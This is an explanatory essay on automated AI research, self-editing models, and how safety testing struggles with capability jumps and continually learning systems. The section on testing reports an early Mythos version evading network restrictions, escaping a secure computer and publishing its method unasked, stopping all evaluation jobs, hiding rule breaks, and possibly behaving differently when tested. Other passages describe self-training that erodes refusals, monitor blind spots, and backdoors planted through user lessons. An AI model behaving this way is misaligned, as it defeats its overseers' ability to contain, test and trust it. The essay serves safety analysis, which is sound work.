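Faster retraining helps only if training is what limits research. Experiments may be a tighter limit, because a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Forethought's formula allows for this by giving thinking and experiments equal weight. Under this formula, 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, make software progress about 15 times faster rather than 900 times. But the formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If experiments took up half the time needed for each improvement and could not be sped up, unlimited thinking would only double the pace.

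Some evidence suggests that researchers could manage with less computation. Those interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario guessed that a tenth of the computation would slow their work by only 40%. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. However, the most informative experiments may be those close to the size of a leading model. Developers can run few of these at a time, and they are slow when training is slow.

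Data could be another limit, since automating the economy with 2026 methods would seem to require records of people doing every kind of job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI researchers would first develop methods that need less data. It predicts that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Two other papers from the autumn of 2026 use similar equations. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), software progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which implies an N of about 2.6. The paper assumes the first doubling lasts four and a half months, so reaching that speed would take about 17 months. Davidson's extra doubling would raise this to about 23 months, a delay of roughly a third. This is more than his 20% because the acceleration is sharper in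 the newer paper.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that make AI cheaper to run from those that make it more capable, and estimates the returns to research for each. Returns were lower for efficiency in 80% of the simulated cases, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Developers can often make a model cheaper to run without training a new one, but the largest capability gains have usually needed a training run. If the paper is right, removing the retraining delay would mostly speed up capability gains, where research already has higher returns.

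## What changes when an AI's learning and the building of its successor merge?

An AI system that both learned from its work and built its own replacement could avoid the wait for retraining, and other things might change too. People have called both activities "self-improvement", but they began as separate ideas.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. Good's machine builds a successor and need not change itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularizing the later phrase "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps with inventing it. Yudkowsky extended Good's argument to a program that rewrites itself, then uses the better version to make the next rewrite. Alan Turing had suggested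 something similar in 1947, when he said that letting a machine alter its own instructions would give it a way to learn from experience.

A developer who builds a separate successor can run it beside the original and keep the original if the successor is worse. A program that rewrites itself removes the need to build a second one, but a bad change may damage the judgement the program needs to notice the damage. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine avoids this by rewriting itself only after it has proved that the change is useful. Nobody knows how to prove this for a language model, whose ability lies in billions of weights that no one wrote by hand.

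### A system that never finishes training

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a mixture of the two. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses Agent-1 to help train Agent-2, mostly by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of games, programming problems and research tasks. By January 2027 this training has become almost continuous. Every day, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights using data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 also works as a researcher, tripling the speed at which the company improves its algorithms.

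By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data for Agent-2 itself, and two more are updating its weights. Agent-2 now also does the research and looks for better ways to learn from the data.

The scenario still has generations. Daily training improves Agent-2 within its existing design, but a change of design produces a successor. Thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One lets a model think and remember in long lists of numbers instead of written words. The other has a model use a lot of computation to find a good answer, then trains it to reach the same answer with much less. Agent-3 is the new system that includes both.

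In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 doesn't learn from the public, because OpenBrain decides not to release it. The company instead spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks. The scenario also expects progress to level off. If research became 100 times faster, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 might halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times. Five to ten years of ordinary progress would then take 18 to 36 days.

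Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the pace in 2027 could easily be five times slower or faster than they described. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, has since returned to the 2027 date in its November 2026 forecast, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists that forecast among its references.

### A model that edited its own weights

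The 27-billion-weight model that directly edited some of its own weights is much closer to the idea of a program that rewrites itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the model, an open one called Qwen3.5, its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write Python code to inspect and change the weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or read its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The software blocked gradients, which ordinary training uses to decide how to adjust each weight, so every change had to come from the model's own reasoning.

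In one early session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and looked for a direction, u, that separated them. It then weakened that direction in some of its weight tables with

new W = W − αuuᵀW

where W is a table of weights and α is the fraction to remove. Its first edits, in the later layers, made it worse. An edit to layer 8 with α at 0.05 did better in all three of its tests, and raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

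For the main experiment, Fan and colleagues added a final check. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw it. The table shows the changes in percentage points for all eight sessions.

| Session | Outcome | Final check | 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Submitted | +6.6 | +4.0 |
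| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit survived the model's own tests | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the check | +0.2 | – |
| 8 | Submitted | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance. The best edit simply raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of a certain type. According to the model's explanation, this makes the layers' memory fade faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

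However, the improvement seems to come almost entirely from finishing more answers. The share that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Since unfinished answers count as wrong, one can work out how often the finished ones were right:

before: 57.2 / 66.4 ≈ 86.1%

after: 63.8 / 73.9 ≈ 86.3%

The model may have reasoned slightly better than this suggests, because the problems it newly finished could be harder than average. But the main improvement was fixing the original model's tendency to get stuck without answering. On one problem, it had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

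As Fan and colleagues say, the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the sessions. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Had session 8 come first, the next submitted edit would have lowered the model's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find a useful edit to itself, but it doesn't show that one edit helps the model find the next.

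The comparison with smaller models is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on one session for each size in a single family of models. The model with two billion weights made no edit, the one with four billion broke itself and withdrew its changes, and the one with nine billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But the largest model also withdrew its edit when it worked under the same token limit as the others. Its successful sessions used a lower limit, which allowed many more tests.

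In a second experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight table in a copy of the largest model, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the right table, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. On six tests with images, which the model had not used for the repair, the copy's score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original. This is impressive troubleshooting, but there was only one fault, and it was very easy to spot.

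Two days later, much of the same group published *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), in which a model of the same size worked in a text simulation of a household. Between working periods, which the paper calls days, the model had a "night" to edit its weights. Each night began with the weights the last one had left, so changes could accumulate. Over four nights, the model kept one edit. On unseen tasks, the edited model succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original.

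Here too the edit reduced the share of steps in which the model ran out of tokens before acting, from 45.9% to 39.5%. The gain lasted through the remaining nights, which is one part of continual learning. There is still no example of one successful self-edit building on another.

### What a merger would speed up, and what would hold it back

The most obvious benefit is the time saved on new training runs, but Davidson estimated in a spreadsheet that this would be a factor of roughly three at most for a developer that already trains continuously. Training would still use chips (five data centres of them for Agent-2), and eliminating final training runs would not free many. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a released model.

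A merged system could also get faster feedback on research ideas, because it could try a change on itself and see within hours whether its work improved. But experiments take time, even on the small scale of the self-editing model. When its answers could run to 16,384 tokens, each test was so slow that it managed only a few. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it tested far more often and found an edit worth keeping. It may not be possible to shorten tests this way for ideas that need experiments close to full size. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do.

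Experience from deployment could feed straight into the next version, as Cursor already does with Composer. A research system would have an especially good supply, because an AI company uses its own system and can record everything its AI researchers try. Forgetting would matter more in such a system than in an ordinary product, because it could lose the abilities that produce further progress. If each daily update erased 0.1% of the system's remaining earlier abilities and nothing restored them, about 30% would be gone after a year (0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69). Training a new generation from scratch removes this kind of damage, so a developer might want to do it occasionally even if it no longer had to.

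Perhaps the most powerful advantage, which Pope described, is that the system could choose its own training data. For example, it could set itself thousands of exercises in designing experiments. The risk is that errors compound. If the system misjudges which of its answers are good, it will train on its mistakes, and the next version will repeat them and rely on them when judging its own answers.

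Checks help, but quick ones can be unreliable. In the self-editing experiment, the edits from sessions 1 and 8 both scored +2.5 points in the final check, but one turned out to be almost worthless and the other was the best of all. If a system tries one edit a day, most of them useless, and its check wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones, well over a dozen of those will get through in a year. A longer check would catch more of them but sacrifice some of the speed that made the merger attractive.

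### How much AI research AI already does

AI systems now do a large share of the routine work at the companies that build them. The same September 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cites Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The 26% is a rough figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also found no sustained doubling of its overall pace.

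OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. According to an OpenAI figure quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research computation spent on running AI programmers grew 100-fold in six months. This measures how heavily the company uses them, but not how much faster its research goes.

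Evidence on more open-ended research is mixed. An automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety, and can sometimes predict more accurately which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

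In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers and asked the original researchers to judge the results. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers rejected both papers they produced. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an AI system can carry out a project without doing it well enough to satisfy an expert.

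Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual researchers vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff reported roughly fourfold gains with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the size of these numbers hard to interpret.

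### Does the loop feed itself yet?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether he is right depends on the definition. AI helps to improve AI, but better computer chips have long helped engineers to design better chips without causing runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask more narrowly whether AI progress would still speed up if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

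In their model, it would if

return to research × productivity gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is r in Eth and Davidson's model. The paper measures it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The middle term is how much more productive AI research becomes when the best model gains one point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 comes from past data on how index scores rise with effective compute, and corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles.

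With a return of 1, the threshold is a productivity gain of about 15% per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, the paper estimates that the real gain since the arrival of AI programmers has been about 9%:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Doubling algorithmic efficiency would have to double research productivity to keep the acceleration going, but at present it raises productivity by only about half. This is much like a k of 0.6 in the nuclear example, where each improvement that people make would eventually lead to about two and a half improvements in total.

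The result is sensitive to the first term, the return to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. At 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the loop would already be sustaining itself. At 0.5, the threshold would rise to about 31%. The comparison is rough because these studies don't all measure research effort in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been increasing lately, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

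The September paper is more worried in tone. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They conclude that the evidence, though preliminary and sometimes indirect, is consistent with an intelligence explosion, and that AI could automate most AI research within a few years. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. It matters that people from competing laboratories signed the paper, but it is not entirely independent of the estimates in earlier sections, since Davidson and Eth are also among its authors.

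The two papers disagree less than their difference in tone suggests. Both accept that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself and that it is getting stronger. Naam (2026) is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* he reads AI performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index gives him some support, because the best score stayed close to its old trend line up to September. But a loop still below the threshold for sustaining itself might have little visible effect on that line, so we can't use the index to judge how near the threshold is.

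A loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If half of the computation in training goes to a stage that AI can't improve, improvements to the other stages can't reduce the total by more than half. Similarly, unlimited thinking can't remove the time that experiments take.

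The self-editing model faced a similar limit. It could gain a lot by finishing more answers, but if it finished them all with the same accuracy as before on finished answers, its overall accuracy would stop at about 86%. To improve further, it would have to get better at mathematics. Spurts of progress seem most likely where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least likely in the design of new network architectures.

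### Practice that a data centre can't supply

An acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from broader ones useful in the rest of the economy. Only the first kind has to feed back into research for progress to accelerate. A company's AI could therefore improve faster at mathematics, programming and optimising AI, while its ability to run a hospital improves at the old rate.

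Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that we should expect this. He thinks that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most jobs lack the material for practice. Programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve this problem, because it can't learn from data that nobody has collected.

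He doesn't think simulation would solve it either. An isolated system can't check whether what it learns from its simulated restaurant applies to real ones. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular programming test, and programming is one of the easier things to grade. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Some information also doesn't exist until a product is on sale, because customers reveal what they want by what they buy.

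The obvious reply is that a superhuman learner could be deployed knowing little about restaurants and learn the business in days, rather like Sutskever's 15-year-old. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument, because the researchers would have every subject with checkable answers, thousands of games, and all the practical problems of running an AI company. A learning method that worked on all of these might well work on restaurants too, though no one can be sure in advance.

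Reed also relies on the claim that reinforcement learning improves skills one at a time. He cites the company Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building a training exercise to fix a single failure in a leading model. He notes that when an interviewer pressed Amodei for reasons to expect wider benefits, Amodei could offer only an analogy with the early days of pretraining. Some newer evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's large gain on the robot test extended to tasks the company had never trained the model to do. This is one company's account of one test, but similar results from others would count against Reed's claim.

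His argument applies most strongly to a closed merger like Agent-2, which learns from its own output and from whatever recordings OpenBrain can buy. A system that also learned from millions of customers would get the practice he says is missing, but it would have to wait for the customers' results. An AI researcher can try a thousand changes to a training program in a day, but it takes much longer to find out whether people come back to a new restaurant.

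## Can safety tests cope with jumps and with models that keep changing?

Developers and governments mostly test an AI model for dangers before its release, assuming customers will use the same model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. For example, a government institute might try to get a model to help with a biological weapon and report what it found. The report stays accurate until the next version comes out, because a frozen model doesn't change with use.

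A jump weakens this arrangement because testers design tests around the models they already know. Continual learning also weakens it, since a model that passed in January may behave differently by June.

### Tests that a new model has outgrown

Several tests were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it 35 hacking challenges from the Cybench collection, and it solved every one in all ten attempts.

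Anthropic also had to decide whether Mythos could speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The model did so well on measurable tasks that Anthropic relied mainly on what its staff thought of the model's work. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was an even chance it could after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic decided that Mythos was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

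Trend lines can give some warning that the old tests are no longer enough. The newest point on a graph often looks like a break in the trend, so Anthropic also recalculated its capability index as it would have stood at each past release to check whether Mythos was unusual. But only a finished model can be scored, and a lead of about five months doesn't show which new dangers to look for.

Some tests take place earlier, during training. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several saved versions of Mythos, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score from any of them. It also used Opus 4.6 to summarise several hundred thousand records from Mythos's training. Mythos tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

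Anthropic added a 24-hour review before staff could use Mythos widely, because the model had shown early signs of strong ability. Employees could use earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked good. This time, Anthropic limited the first usable version to a small group while specialists ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real programming requests, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. The model refused, and the reviewers found no sign of consistent harmful goals.

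The review missed the worst behaviour. In one later test, an early version followed an instruction to escape from a secure computer and message a researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When an employee asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped everyone's evaluation jobs. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first gave staff access.

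Rarity explains part of the failure. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, reviewers who examined 10,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of seeing no case at all:

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If a behaviour occurs in about 1 in 100,000 sessions, testers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic says that its automated tests can't easily imitate very long sessions, and that a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of real use. Measurements of the model's internal activity also suggested that it considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the main behavioural trials, so its good behaviour in those trials may not fully carry over to real use. A model therefore needs monitoring after its tests, even if it is never updated.

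### How learning can undo safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Oxford AIGI points out that the same weights store these refusals and the model's skills, so a model that can forget old abilities can also forget its safety training. This can happen without an attacker. For example, if a programming assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, and security professionals often object when it refuses legitimate requests, it may gradually learn to give in whenever someone objects.

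Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured a loss of this kind in three small models, each of which practised mathematical reasoning on problems it generated itself. After 500 training steps, the models refused far fewer of 520 harmful requests than before.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 98.7% | 75.4% |
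| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Qwen complied with about 1 in 100 harmful requests before self-training and about 30 in 100 afterward, although the training had nothing to do with harmful requests. Most of the increase came in the first 200 steps, and a second self-training method had similar effects. Larger models with more thorough safety training might be less affected, but the consistency of the result is worrying.

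*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that safety declined when agents learned from harmless experience, in runs of up to 800 steps. Adding examples of refusals to that experience helped, but the agents then refused too many harmless requests.

A system can become less safe even if its weights never change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each assistant worked for a fictional person whose emails, finances, health records and other data filled 89 files. It did five ordinary tasks and could update itself after each one. The researchers then switched off updates and gave it five more tasks, all of which it could complete safely. One assistant had built a tool that removed private details only when asked.

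Assistants that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for identical assistants that had not. Das and colleagues had searched for tasks on which the unchanged assistant stayed safe, so it failed on safety in none of them, while the updated assistants failed in 43.9%. A fairer comparison covers all 3,435 tasks that the search tried, on which the updated assistants failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. The difference is still substantial, but both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the search was designed to find failures.

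People can read and delete bad notes, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from a model's weights. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from instructions or memory but only 55% of those from tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked the data.

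Pooling lessons from many users adds the risk that some will plant harmful ones on purpose. Patel asks how a company could stop them from adding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A group could, for example, reward a shared programming model for omitting a security check when the code contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests wouldn't contain the phrase, so the model would pass. Large batches would dilute a single user's lessons, but perhaps not those from thousands of fake accounts. The danger is plausible, but neither Patel nor the other authors who raise it have measured it in a model that learns from its users.

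### Testing where a model is heading

If each customer has a private copy that learns every day, a developer with 10,000 customers would have 10,000 new versions to test daily. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, consider full testing after every change infeasible. They propose to study the paths that a system's behaviour can take as it learns. At any moment, its output y comes from

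P(y | z, x)

where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. A frozen model always starts from the same z. In a system that learns, z depends on everything that has happened to it, so two customers can ask the same question and get answers from what are in effect different models.

Before release, testers would put many copies of the system through long simulated histories. Some copies would meet ordinary users, some hostile ones, and some would choose their own tasks. The testers would regularly pause the learning to run normal safety tests, because a system that learned from the tests might simply learn to pass them.

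The records would then be used to train a monitor that predicts how a copy will behave after its next experiences. If an accountancy firm's copy started to resemble simulated copies that later shared one client's details with another, the developer could stop the learning or restore an earlier version before the firm's copy did the same.

Prediction may fail if small differences between copies of a system grow quickly, as small differences do in the weather. Suppose the difference between two copies doubles every 100 sessions. A difference of 0.1% would grow about a thousandfold in 1,000 sessions, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 330 sessions. A system could also have a harmful pattern of behaviour that it enters only after rare inputs and then can't easily leave. Testing could reveal such a pattern but couldn't rule one out,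 however many test runs went well.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that make prediction easier, such as ones that shrink small differences instead of amplifying them. A system could also pause its own learning when the forecasts become unreliable. They argue that output filters are not enough, because filters designed for the released version may miss behaviour the model learns later. Their proposal seems sensible, but it is still a research plan, and nobody knows how predictable a widely used system would be.

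### Holding part of the model still

Another approach is to limit what learning can change. Liu, Fu and Ho found that the internal features most responsible for refusals made up less than 2% of those they examined. Suppressing these features in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while suppressing random ones had no consistent effect. They then repeated the self-training with a penalty for disturbing the refusal features. Refusal rates stayed above 95%, and the models improved at mathematics about as much as before.

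The result needs independent confirmation. Liu, Fu and Ho report the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and they set a generous limit of 18% on harmless requests wrongly refused. *SafeEvo* (2026) also found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model had several overlapping sets of components that could each produce refusals, and that these sets shifted gradually during safety training. If they also shift during later learning, a developer could protect one set while the model came to depend on another.

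Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, restrict every weight instead of a chosen few. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. If three neighbouring levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. A weight stored as 0.3 can therefore move anywhere within that range, and rounding will still return it to 0.3. The method uses this spare room to store new lessons:

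new weight = released weight + M × tanh(u)

Training sets u, and M is the distance to the nearer edge of the range, minus a small safety margin. Since tanh(u) lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its range.

The method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts in published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma. In two runs, Liu, Lu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-weight model six tasks in sequence while rehearsing the earlier ones. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But it became worse at learning, and in the first run its score on whichever task was newest fell from 0.761 at the start to 0.376 at the end.

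The spare room also runs out, because each lesson uses up some of it. A developer can restore it by rounding the updated weights again, which produces a new file and lowers the model's score on a set of general tests by about 0.8 percentage points. Liu, Lu and colleagues leave open whether this cycle can continue indefinitely. The spacing between levels grew by a third over nine such renewals and showed no sign of levelling off.

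Liu, Lu and colleagues do not claim that a safety certificate for the released file also covers the updated model. In one failed experiment, every weight was within its range but the model could no longer predict text, with a perplexity of 2.1 million. A model whose weights stay within their ranges could presumably also stop refusing harmful requests. The benefit of their method is that a developer who discovers a problem can remove the update and get back exactly the model that passed the tests.

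### When does a changed model need new tests?

Some provisions of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Wilf-Townsend warns that training computation will become a less reliable guide to danger if models gain abilities through use. For example, a university laboratory might start with a model that knows little about dangerous biology and unintentionally teach it a great deal.

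Responsibility would also become harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect it. Regulating AI companies instead of individual models wouldn't fully solve this, because the change happened after the model had left the company.

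When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes its assessment of risk. Comparing with the last report is better than comparing with the last version, because small gains can add up across versions. But this requirement could miss a model that stopped refusing harmful requests without becoming more capable, as might happen with continual learning.

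In an essay, Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the version that passed its tests, and retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit. A basic version would need few resources. On a test with 520 harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 98% to 95% would mean about 16 more failures to refuse, enough to notice. Oxford AIGI also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned, so that investigators can trace a failure. Neither measure would reliably catch behaviour that appears once in 100,000 sessions.

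Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections to a single test before release, because he expects the line between training and deployment to disappear. Inspections could also cover models that a company uses only internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos for months. But a model could change a lot between inspections. More than 400 of Composer's five-hour cycles fit into a quarter, and the small models in the self-training experiment lost much of their safety training in 200 steps. Inspections would work better alongside automatic checks on every update, especially for pooled models, which have only one current version to test.

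### Whether to legislate now

Patel thinks it would be a mistake to write safety rules into law now, because nobody knows what AI systems will look like in a year, let alone in ten. Rules designed for models that don't change after release could force companies to focus on a release test that no longer means much. He notes that most alignment techniques aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote from a 2025 research conference, makes the same point. A law requiring these techniques could soon be out of date.

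But almost all the models now in use are frozen, and tests before release still apply to them. In December 2025, Patel himself expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. Waiting that long would leave many generations of ordinary models without legally required tests, and any of them could bring a jump in capabilities. Oxford AIGI also thinks continual learning in leading models is fairly distant by AI standards, but sees this as a reason to start developing the tools and rules now.

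Wilf-Townsend argues that policymakers should already consider how their plans would work for models that change, though he does not propose a particular law. He notes that continuous monitoring could invade users' privacy, because a user's private copy of a model may have learned from medical or business records. A law could answer part of Patel's objection by requiring developers to keep their models within stated safety limits. It could let a regulator set the timing and methods of the tests, so that the regulator could move from tests at release to monthly inspections without waiting for a new law.
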